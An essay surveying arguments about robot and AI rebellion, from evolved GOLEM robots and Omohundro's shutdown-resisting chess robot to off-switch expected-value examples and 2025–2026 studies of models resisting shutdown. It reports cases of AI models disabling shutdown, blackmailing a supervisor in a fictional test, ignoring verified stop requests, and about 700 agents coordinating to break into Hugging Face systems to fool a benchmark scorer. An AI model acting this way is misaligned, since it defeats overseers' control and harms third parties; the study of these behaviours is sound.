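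The laboratory was later more hopeful about cost. *Computer Creativity in the Automatic Design of Robots* (Pollack, Hornby and colleagues, 2003) presented automatic design as a cheap way to get complex bodies with controllers closely adapted to them. That would reduce the cost of design, but not the price of motors, batteries and sensors. Maja Mataric, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, thought the printed bodies were an amazing feat, but she told the Associated Press in 2000 that it was not at all clear how to design and manufacture a sensor in the same way.

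### Alarm about robots that make robots

Some people saw GOLEM as the beginning of what the pessimists had predicted. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had published an essay that spring warning that such technologies could lead to human extinction. The New York Times' *Scientists have succeeded in developing a robot that makes robots* reported that he responded to GOLEM by saying there are probably things people can do but shouldn't. Philip Husbands, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sussex, told the newspaper that the work was primitive but a first step towards something very important.

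*Science Fiction or reality*, in the University of Virginia student newspaper The Cavalier Daily, went further and compared the plastic robots with HAL and the Terminator. It suggested that they might have the minds of insects within a few years. Paul Humphreys, who chaired the university's philosophy department, called them "plastic cockroaches" that might be harder to contain later. The arrow robot ran on seven artificial neurons, while a cockroach's brain has about a million. Michael Gorman, another Virginia professor, thought the name GOLEM was a hint that its makers knew they might be creating a monster, since the golem of Jewish folklore is a clay servant that becomes dangerous.

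Lipson and Pollack told Traubman that Joy's scenario was very far from reality. In the paper, they wrote that there were "many, many further steps" before the technology could become dangerous. They were right, because the robots did not reproduce. A computer designed them, a printer made their bodies and people finished them, while the robots could only crawl. To reproduce without help, the robots would have to find plastic and electricity and make motors and chips. They would also have to build new printers and computers, because otherwise their population could never outgrow the equipment that people had given them.

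Lipson expected printers to produce circuits and motors eventually. By 2005 he had left Brandeis and had built robots from cubes that each carried an electronic copy of the blueprint. Greenfieldboyce (2005) reported on American public radio that a tower of these cubes could make a copy of itself in a couple of minutes if somebody fed it new ones. This was much closer to reproduction than GOLEM was, because the robot did the assembling. But Lipson said the cubes had to arrive in a particular place at a particular time. The difficult manufacturing was also done before the copying began.

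Pollack was only partly sceptical about self-improving machines. He and Lipson ended their paper by suggesting that better printers, better simulations and tiny machines built like computer chips might lead to "escape velocity", Moravec's name for progress that sustains itself. Five years later, in *Wired*, he rejected the idea that robots would improve like chips. The two positions are compatible if he thought self-sustaining progress was possible but a long way off. On his university page, Pollack describes open-ended innovation among large numbers of self-interested learning programs as still to be achieved, and says he advises companies on how to limit their expectations of AI.

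### Intelligence without a mind

Pollack (2006), in *Mindless Intelligence*, argued that AI had stalled because researchers were preoccupied with simulating the human mind. He wanted them to study the intelligence of natural systems outside the mind, which he linked to subjects such as evolution, self-organisation and embryogenesis, the process by which a single cell grows into an animal. GOLEM is a small example of this kind of intelligence, since the program arrived at symmetrical bodies, which engineers know work well, without any engineering knowledge.

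This approach makes a scheming machine seem less likely. To scheme, a machine needs an aim of its own, some idea of what people know and want, and a plan it hides from them. Researchers trying to copy the human mind might end up building all three, because people scheme. A process like GOLEM's can produce a clever design even though nothing in the process makes plans.

But a mindless process can still produce harmful or deceptive results. Some orchids attract male wasps by looking and smelling like female wasps, without planning to. Natural selection also produced the human mind, so a machine that starts from a mindless process may later develop a mind. Warwick's argument about the will to survive depends on this kind of selection.

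When Lipson and Pollack ran GOLEM on 16 processors at once, simple robots finished their trials sooner and so reproduced faster than complicated ones. The researchers meant to reward only the distance a robot travelled, but the program also rewarded simplicity. This unwanted pressure was harmless, and they noticed it and knew how to prevent it. In a larger system, such a pressure could be much harder to find, and looking for bad intentions would not help, because the pressure can arise without them.

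Pollack's diagnosis of AI has held up only in part. In the same year, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a method of training neural networks with many layers, which helped revive the field. Pollack was right that AI did not need a theory of how the mind works. But the language models that followed learned to imitate what minds produce by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. They picked up descriptions of human motives and tricks, so the reassurance that a mindless approach seemed to offer applies less well to them than to GOLEM.

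### Robots and software by 2026

Moravec's forecast about computers came true early. By the early 2020s a single data-centre chip could perform more than 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, the rate he had associated with human-level robots in 2040. The comparison is rough, because these operations are simpler than the instructions he had in mind and the chips are far too expensive for a household robot. Even so, a lack of computing power is no longer a good explanation for what robots cannot do.

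On his timetable, robots should by now be well past mice and approaching monkeys, yet when Brooks looked in July 2026 for robots that could care for old people, he found none. He was checking his own predictions and may have been a strict judge. Robots have improved greatly since 2005, most obviously driverless taxis, which carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. But these taxis do one job, on roads that their operators know in detail, whereas a mouse can climb, dig, build a nest and pick up food with its paws.

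Software has moved much faster. By 2026 ordinary AI models could read computer code, which Brooks had thought beyond any program in 2017, and write long programs of their own. Lipson had told Traubman in 2000 that robot mechanics had made great progress while robot intelligence was "very, very behind", and compared the intelligence of NASA's Mars rover Sojourner to a cockroach's. Now no robot can be trusted to help somebody out of bed, though an AI model can explain in detail how to do it.

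One reason for the difference is that a language model can learn from billions of pages that people have already written, while there is no comparable record of how hard a hand should press on a wet plate. Practising on real plates is slow and breaks some of them. Practice in simulation is fast, but it has the same problem that slowed GOLEM's arrow and pusher. Engineers now often vary the simulated friction at random during training so that a robot cannot rely on one wrong value. This helps a lot with walking but less with cloth, food and people, which are much harder to simulate.

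Pollack was therefore right about robots, at least for the 20 years after his article, but progress in robots turned out to be a poor measure of progress in machine intelligence. The pessimists he described feared humanoids, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were programs without bodies.

The shortage of capable robots still limits what such a program could do. It depends on people to make its chips, repair the buildings it runs in and supply its electricity. If it wiped out humanity now, it would soon stop working, much like the robots in Čapek's play. That gives a program with long-term aims a good reason to keep people alive, though it would not stop one that did not plan that far ahead.

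The gap could also close faster than Pollack expected. He attributed the high price of robots largely to the engineering work of designing them, and AI models can already do part of that work. If they come to do most of it, new designs will become cheap, as he hoped when he built GOLEM. Factories would still have to make the parts, and people would still have to test each robot on a real floor to see whether it slipped.

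## Whether a machine would have a reason to rebel

Pollack, and Brooks in his later essays, argued mainly that robots still had far to go. Another objection is that the fear of an uprising is anthropomorphism, ascribing human motives or feelings to a thing without evidence that it has them. This objection would hold even for a machine that could do everything a person can. People resent taking orders, and some want power, so they expect a clever machine to feel the same way.

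### The argument that nobody would build in a motive

The argument has four premises:

1. Resentment and the wish to dominate come from the evolution of animals.
2. Robots did not evolve, because people design them.
3. Nobody would design a robot to have those motives.
4. A robot without them would have no reason to rebel.

In *How the Mind Works*, a popular book published in 1997, the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that Asimov had needed a special law to make his robots protect themselves, because self-preservation does not automatically appear in a complicated machine. It is just as easy to build a robot that lets itself fall apart. One of his examples was the cruise missile, an intelligent machine designed to destroy itself.

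Pinker thought the law against harming people made sense only if evil comes with intelligence. He found the same assumption in the stories of the golem, Frankenstein's monster and HAL. He argued that malevolence "does not come free with computation but has to be programmed in". He said a word processor would not turn wicked, and asked what it would want even if it could.

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accused people who predict disaster of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else, as despots' goals came from natural selection. He also expected engineers to build safeguards into AI as they do into table saws, and thought progress was slow enough for them to correct mistakes along the way. Brooks had said much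 the same about adding controls.

Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, gave a shorter version in March 2011 on a website where school pupils question scientists. In *do your robots ever rebel and take over the world?* (Winfield, Thomas and colleagues, 2011), he answered that people invent and build robots, so only an evil genius would make one that could rebel. He was more worried about accidents. If engineers lost control of tiny flying robots they had made, the robots could do damage without rebelling, and he gave this as a reason for his own work on safety. Such an accident requires no motive, so the four premises do not rule it out.

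The premise about evolution is the safest of the four. The premise about design is harder to accept now than it was in 1997. Lipson and Pollack's robots evolved through selection, Warwick expected a "will to survive" to arise the same way, and language models learn from human writing, which includes expressions of resentment and ambition.

In *Sci-Fi AI*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere finds two usual motives for robot rebellions in fiction. Some robots rebel because people mistreat them. Others, usually military systems, decide that their creators are a threat and attack in what they take to be self-defence. LaBossiere suggests that designers could leave out resentment, or even the desire to be free, though he warns that such safeguards might fail. Removing resentment would not stop a machine that acts in self-defence, because it does not need to resent anyone to attack.

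### Hibbard's plan for choosing the motives

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison agreed that people can design the motives of machines, but he still saw a need for caution. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he argued that people cannot change the competitive motives evolution gave them, whereas they can choose the motives of machines. Even among apes, hostility to strangers is not inevitable, since bonobos are much less violent toward them than other chimpanzees are. He thought it would be very dangerous to give machines social emotions such as anger and jealousy, though machines could imitate feelings to be pleasant company without acting on them.

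Hibbard did not trust designers to make this choice alone, because he considered intelligence the ultimate source of power and expected it to attract people who wanted to rule. He called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, backed by international treaties. He opposed the outright ban that Bill Joy had proposed, because he thought the machines would be too useful for people to give up and that regulated ones could help detect those built illegally.

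Hibbard proposed that machines should value the long-term well-being of all humans, which people would express through their happiness. He saw that such a machine might kill people whom nothing could make happy, so he suggested that it should keep counting each dead person as maximally unhappy. Critics in online discussions said that such machines would fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard called this absurd, arguing that a super-intelligent machine would be better than people at recognising humans and their happiness.

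Hibbard's answer deals with a machine that mistakes a doll for a person. But a machine could know the difference and still make dolls if the rule in its program rewarded smiles. The details of the rule therefore matter, and Hibbard had already had to fix his once.

Hibbard also wanted to limit how much computing power machines could take. Machines would need to predict the world accurately, and more computing power would help, so a machine built only to predict accurately might take resources that people needed. Under his proposal, machines could expand only when they expected a net gain in human happiness. He had noticed that a harmless aim can give a machine a reason to harm people, and this point became the main reply to Pinker's argument.

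### The chess robot

"The Basic AI Drives" (2008), by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that unless its designers took special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. According to *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro chose chess because the roboticist Ron Arkin had just ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines.

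The argument relies on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, starts with the answer that roboticists often give to nervous onlookers, "We can always unplug it!" A chess robot can't win games while unplugged, so if it picks whatever action leads to the most wins, it will try to stay plugged in. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will also have a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. Murder would not lower its score, which counts only chess wins.

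Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, but that people in some of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in 2003 with the paper-clip machine that Brooks later dismissed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, did so in 2008. All three could agree with Pinker that goals do not come from intelligence, but they drew the opposite lesson, that a very intelligent machine might have a goal that left no room for people.

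Ordinary chess programs do not behave like Omohundro's robot. Deep Blue compared only chess moves, so it could not consider being unplugged. The argument applies only to a machine that can represent its own shutdown, predict that somebody might cause it, and act to prevent it. A Roomba met none of these conditions, so the argument was no reason to fear the robots of 2008. An AI agent that can read its operator's messages and run commands on a computer may meet all three.

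The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds a gap in the general version of the argument, which Bostrom published in 2012. Bostrom held that certain instrumental goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Thorstad replies that a machine may have several final goals. If one is to respect what people want, staying on could help with the others and still be the wrong choice given all the machine's goals. Predicting whether a machine would resist shutdown requires knowing which goals it has and how much each counts.

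### What an off switch is worth

Suppose a machine scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it does not, and always picks the action with the highest average score. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes.

Suppose a machine scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off first, which has a 10% chance of happening. If it leaves the switch alone, its average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish, and if the extra time and effort lower its score by 0.01, it scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A machine that maximizes its average score would therefore disable the switch, even if it had no resentment of anyone and no desire to survive for its own sake.

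Now suppose that people catch and stop the machine 20 per cent of the time when it tries to disable the switch. Trying is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.79, which is less than the 0.90 from leaving the switch alone, so the machine does not try. In general, it tries only if the chance of a shutdown is greater than the chance of getting caught plus the value lost in the attempt (0.01 here). With these numbers, people need to catch the machine more than 9 per cent of the time to deter it.

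But this deterrent weakens when people most need the switch. If the operator is on the way to press it, the chance of a shutdown is close to 100 per cent, so leaving the switch alone is worth almost nothing to the machine, while disabling it is still worth 0.79. Detection alone would then deter the machine only if people caught it at least 99 per cent of the time.

Much of this depends on the designer. Engineers can put the switch out of the machine's reach, watch the machine more closely or change how it is scored. If stopping on request scored the same 1 as finishing, leaving the switch alone would be worth 1.00 and the machine would gain nothing by tampering. If stopping scored more than finishing, the machine would do best by getting itself switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this result for an agent that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone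 or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will prevent the press if it prefers the expected result of staying on, and press the button itself if it prefers the expected result of shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this treatment leaves out what the machine could learn from the request. A person who urgently asks it to stop probably knows of some danger, so finishing the task may no longer be worth 1. In the example without detection, suppose finishing after somebody wanted a shutdown is worth *v*. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.9 + 0.1*v* − 0.01, which is more than 0.90 only if *v* is greater than 0.1. A machine that values finishing against people's wishes at less than 0.1 will leave the switch alone. Thorstad compares such a machine to his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks.

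The dog example is a good argument against the view that resistance is inevitable, but it applies only if the machine gives weight to what people want, and somebody has to make sure that it does. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar modelled a trained agent in a new situation. They assumed that it was equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have made it behave perfectly in training. For every such set that favours shutting down, they could construct many others that favour carrying on, so the agent would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained systems generalise. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right that training usually carries over better than their model allows, but people who depend on an off switch need it to carry over in rare emergencies too.

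Another approach is to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button gave them more time. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever run they got. Thorstad objects that an agent with no preference for a longer run will pass up useful work. If the longer run offered a thousand times as many coins, the agent would still choose the short one half the time.

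These proposals show the weak point in the sceptics' case. The machine in the example disables the switch although nobody gave it a wish to survive. Even if nobody wants to design a rebellious robot, designers have to give the machine a reason to accept shutdown as well as leave out bad motives. Human Progress, which publishes a recent version of the sceptics' argument, writes that "properly designed" systems have goals that people control from outside. This is probably true, but such systems are difficult to design.

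### When AI models heard that they would be shut down

By 2025 researchers could test the argument on AI models. Thorstad recounts the most notorious test, in which the AI company Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model access to fictional emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

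Critics can fairly call this scenario contrived, since few real inboxes contain both a shutdown plan and a secret about the person behind it. A model trained on novels and film scripts might also have been continuing the plot. But even if role-play explains the threat, a similar threat could still harm a real supervisor.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a less dramatic test on 13 models. Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive assessment so far. Each model had to solve a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, it was told that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

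The rates changed greatly with the wording. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0 and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports rates as high as 97 per cent under explicit instructions not to interfere, which suggests that some wordings produced more resistance than those Thorstad describes.

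Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same set-up. The reasoning suggested that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting once the instructions gave shutdown priority. Thorstad reports that, in this work, three leading models also stopped resisting when told they were being shut down so that their operators could wipe them and install a more capable system, though a machine with a strong wish to survive should have resisted harder.

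The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* applies the same explanation to the blackmail test, and reports that models in simple scenarios always accepted shutdown when their instructions contained no conflicting goal. It also mentions that some models resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement, and that explicit safety warnings did not eliminate the blackmail, both of which fit the explanation less well.

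These critics make a good case against a survival instinct, which Omohundro never claimed his chess robot had. He claimed that it would stay on to play chess, and a model that gets around a shutdown to finish a list of problems is doing much the same thing. The test resembles the switch example with the chance of a shutdown raised to 100 per cent. Clearer instructions work because they change what counts as success.

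*Existential Indifference* describes a test by Matteo Migliarini and colleagues that looked for self-preservation that did not depend on an unfinished task. A model had to decide whether new software should replace old software, and its instructions cast it sometimes as the old system and sometimes as the new one. The researchers inferred a bias if the model invented costs of switching when it was the old system but dismissed the same costs when it was the new one. The test is clever, but a model could also produce this pattern by arguing for whichever side it had been given.

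Other work suggests how such a bias could arise unintentionally. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaire studies in which larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals, and models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Developers use such training to make models more helpful. The paper warns, however, that choosing to keep running in a test does not show that a model has a motive or intention.

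*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. Researchers gave a model further training on short answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving, because shutdown would lose unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. In one later conversation, the model played a university help-desk assistant whose accounts were moving to a new system. It argued for its own continuation strongly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though it did not refuse or deceive anyone. The researchers instilled this disposition deliberately, but the result shows that training on text alone can produce what Pinker said somebody would have to program in.

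### Requests to stop in the middle of a job

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much larger test. The researchers took records of AI agents working on software, cut each record at a random point and inserted a request to stop. They combined 150 tasks and work sessions, six kinds of request, ten positions in each record and seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers blocked any further commands, so they measured what each model tried to do next.

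The models usually stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers, or roughly one trial in 50 overall. The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks with no way to check who had sent the request. In a further test, they hid a false request in a file or query result that the agent had to read. The correct response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands.

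| Model | Did not stop, signature check available (%) | Did not stop, no signature check (%) | Stopped for a hidden false request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Some disobedience is therefore sensible. Qwen ignored every false request to stop, but without a signature check it also ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. Gemini usually obeyed genuine requests, but almost anyone who could add a sentence to its files could stop it. A robot guard is useless if any passer-by can switch it off, but a robot that demands proof may keep going when its owner tells it to stop.

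Suspicion doesn't explain every failure to comply. In the developer sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. Another AI model sorted the reasons the agents gave, and the most common in those sessions, at 25.8 per cent, was that the task came first. In one case Kimi confirmed a request and then put off stopping because its finished work was "unsubmitted". In another, it was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop, which led it to hurry. None of the main categories was a wish to survive, although between 8 and 17 per cent of the answers fell under "other". Many agents gave no reason and just issued the next command.

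The kind of request also mattered. Models complied most reliably when they were told that the people who had asked for the work had cancelled it. This would be expected if the models were acting to complete the task, since a cancelled task gives them no reason to continue. But in the developer sessions, a plain order from a human overseer worked almost as well, so the pattern is only suggestive.

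Biyani and colleagues also checked whether their tests looked artificial by having two other AI models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher after the request, while the developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that real transcripts received in a separate comparison. This makes it less likely that the models were only role-playing in the developer sessions, but does not rule it out, because the scores did not come from the models under test.

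In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 earlier studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure, covered it fully and applied outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

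The experiments do not refute Pinker's main claim. None of them shows that a machine resents people or wants to rule them, and most of the resistance is best explained as an ordinary attempt to finish a job. But they are evidence against the further inference that a machine without human resentment will not resist. Some models did resist, at rates from almost zero to over 90 per cent depending on the model, the instructions and the setting.

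Resistance of this kind is still far from rebellion. An agent that keeps repairing software after being told to stop is pursuing an outcome that somebody asked for, whereas an uprising requires an aim of the agent's own. The blackmail prompted only by the threat of replacement comes closer, but it happened in a fictional scenario and did not involve machines acting together. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that came from the agents' instructions, and gave the agents no chance to prevent a request from being sent. A goal that a model learned in training and that no operator could cancel would be a harder test of Pinker's argument.

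## Whether machines could act together

An uprising would take organised belligerence, meaning coordinated hostile action by many machines that share an aim. A single AI agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop is only disobedient.

If a hospital delivery robot would not stop, the staff could block the corridor with a bed and wait for its battery to run down. To hold the building, a hundred such robots would need a common aim, because robots that each tried to finish their own deliveries would mostly get in each other's way. They would have to communicate, so that some could guard the doors while others charged. They would need electricity and spare parts for as long as the dispute lasted. They would also have to overcome the staff, the police and every machine that still obeyed people.

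### Robot teams in the 2000s

Engineers were already getting robots to coordinate. In the Centibots project, SRI International, a research institute in California, assembled a team of about 100 small wheeled robots with funding from the US military's research agency. The robots had to explore a building they had no map of, find a particular object and keep watch over it. A few robots with laser scanners went in first and combined their measurements into one map. The others used the map to divide up the search, and the robots communicated by radio.

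The European Swarm-bots project, led from Brussels by Marco Dorigo, built about 35 round robots that each had a gripper and could be picked up in one hand. If a gap in the floor was too wide for one robot, several gripped one another and crossed it as a chain. No robot was in charge. The researchers evolved some of the controllers in simulation, much as Lipson and Pollack evolved theirs.

By about 2005, robots could communicate and work toward a common aim, at least for simple tasks. But researchers chose the aim, charged the batteries and repaired whatever broke. The robots could choose which room to search or which neighbour to grip, but they could not choose a different task.

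### Singer's four conditions

P. W. Singer, an American scholar of military technology then at the Brookings Institution in Washington, interviewed scientists, generals and insurgents for his book *Wired for War* (2009). Singer (2009), in *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough To Guide Robot Warriors*, said that nobody could write a book about robots without dealing with revolt, so he gave it a chapter. In May 2009 the online magazine Slate asked him whether the revolt in the Terminator films could come true. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, replied that four conditions would have to be met before machines could take over the world:

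1. The machines have a survival instinct or a will to power.
2. They are more intelligent than people but have no positive human qualities, such as empathy or ethics.
3. They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
4. People have no useful fail-safes or other means of controlling the machines' decisions.

Singer thought none of these held in 2009. Armies bought robots to send where a soldier might die, so a survival instinct would defeat the purpose. One officer told him, "When a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother." This is a good account of what armies wanted, but a robot that nobody minds losing may still have an instrumental reason to survive until it finishes its job.

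On intelligence, Singer pointed out that his Roomba could not work out how to get out from under his sofa. He also expected researchers in social robotics to give thinking machines some of the human qualities that would make them safer. His condition that the machines be more intelligent than people is stricter than organised belligerence requires, since wolves hunt in packs without meeting it. The condition makes more sense for a world takeover, where the machines would have to outwit governments and armies.

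Singer gave the example of the Global Hawk, a large American spy drone. It could take off by itself, fly 3,000 miles, search for a terrorist for 24 hours, return and land. But people on the ground still had to refuel it, replace broken parts and update its instructions.

Warwick had imagined a way around this. *Re* (Fehlinger, 1999), a message to a mailing list, quoted a chapter of Warwick's *In the Mind of the Machine* set in 2050, in which machines keep many people as labourers and give them orders in a very limited vocabulary. Such labourers could do the repairs, but machines would have to win before they could enslave anybody, and they would need fuel and repairs while they were still fighting. Singer's own counter-argument was that Skynet, the computer network in the Terminator films, manipulates and blackmails people into doing what it needs. Machines that could deceive or pay mechanics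 could get repairs without conquering people first.

Singer found it hard to believe that people who had grown up with the Terminator films would forget to install an off switch. In *Discover* magazine's *When Robots Live Among Us*, Hapgood (2008) dismissed robot rebellions in half a sentence because there were plenty of tort lawyers around to apply the brakes. Lawsuits restrain companies that sell robots to the public much more than they restrain an army at war. An army also has a reason to make an off switch hard to use. In Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won’t Ever Happen*, Singer said that nobody wants a robot that Osama bin Laden could turn off by reaching round the back.

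Where the list in Slate has superior intelligence without empathy, the one in Gizmodo has surprise, meaning that the machines must gain their advantages before people notice. Singer thought somebody would push back at each stage on the way to a super-intelligent robot, which is close to Brooks's argument about uppity robots. He was less confident than Brooks, though, and conceded that progress towards the end might become too fast for people to see.

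Neither version covers how the machines would come to agree with one another. Singer was writing about Skynet, a single computer that commands an army of robots, so the question hardly arises. Robots controlled by one program automatically share an aim, but they have an obvious weak point, because they are helpless if people cut the link or destroy the computer. Separate machines are harder to defeat this way, but they first have to find each other and agree on a plan.

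Singer considered the four conditions too high a barrier in the short term, according to TechRadar's *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'*, an interview about the book. He ended the Slate article with a different worry, that people already lived and fought using technology few of them understood. He asked why machines would need to plot a takeover when people could do nothing important without them. This is Warwick's point about dependence, which does not require machines to coordinate.

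### The machines that stay loyal

V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva reviewed Warwick's *March of the Machines* in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000 and called his predictions of a robot rebellion "grossly exaggerated". They regarded machines as "man-made human organs", which extend what people can do. In their view, if some machines did rebel, people could use other machines against them. They expected people to program AI systems to share human goals. A few systems might still go wrong, but the reviewers thought this would be much like the existing problem of human maniacs.

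Comparing machines to organs works well for a crane or a calculator, but it is a weaker reply to Warwick. He was asking what would happen if machines stopped being extensions of people, and the comparison assumes that they never will.

Their point about other machines, which Andrew had also made against Warwick, is much stronger. But it holds only if most machines stay loyal, which depends on whether they share the fault that made the others rebel. The comparison with maniacs relies on the same assumption. A town can cope with one violent person because his neighbours do not have the same condition.

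Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 robots and each has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile. If the robots are all different and turn hostile independently, the chance that exactly *k* turn hostile is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* robots from 100. For *k* = 10, there are about 17.3 trillion ways, and the chance is about 7.0 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the chances for 11 to 100 robots gives a chance of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 13 million, that at least ten turn hostile.

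If all 100 robots run identical software and meet the same trigger, which has a 1 per cent chance of turning them hostile, either all of them turn or none do. The chance of facing 100 hostile robots is therefore 1 per cent. The table also includes a fleet with 50 robots from each of two manufacturers, whose software fails independently.

| Chance that | 100 different robots | Two groups of 50 | 100 identical robots |
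|---|---|---|---|
| at least one turns hostile | 63% | 1.99% | 1% |
| ten or more turn hostile | 1 in 13 million | 1.99% | 1% |
| all 100 turn hostile | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 0.01% | 1% |

Every column has an average of one hostile robot. The owner of the mixed fleet will probably have to deal with a rogue robot at some point, but will almost certainly have at least 90 loyal ones to help. The owner of the identical fleet will usually have no trouble, but one time in a hundred, every robot will turn hostile. Buying from two manufacturers nearly doubles the chance of a serious revolt but makes a total revolt 100 times less likely, because if 50 robots turn hostile, the other 50 will usually stay loyal.

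Most real fleets would fall between these cases, since robots from different companies may still use the same chip or AI model. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault common to all 100 robots would make ten or more hostile robots about 13,000 times as likely as if the robots were independent.

Medvedev and Aldasheva's argument was reasonable in 2000, when factory arms, vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal robots had almost nothing in common, but it is weaker for machines that all run the same program.

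Even so, a shared fault does not make machines cooperate. The South African anti-aircraft guns with sheared pins had the same fault, but none of them had a goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in a joint attack that nobody had asked them to make. The AI company OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately.

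The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and had the right to remove confidential details from the report.

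On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting replies and questions in the same place. By 13 July about 1,200 had used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon discovered how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flag and fail those that had cheated. Much of the board's effort then went into finding a way to fool this scorer.

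One agent did much of the organising. METR estimated that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Other agents looked for those that had nearly used up their computing allowance and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the rest useful information. The agents also developed simple conventions, such as posting HOLD or VETO, to avoid interfering with each other.

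The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on the company's systems, that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server release restricted files. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and by the next morning they had spread through much of the company's infrastructure. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, rather than steal answers to the tasks.

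The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they had already calculated and received full marks.

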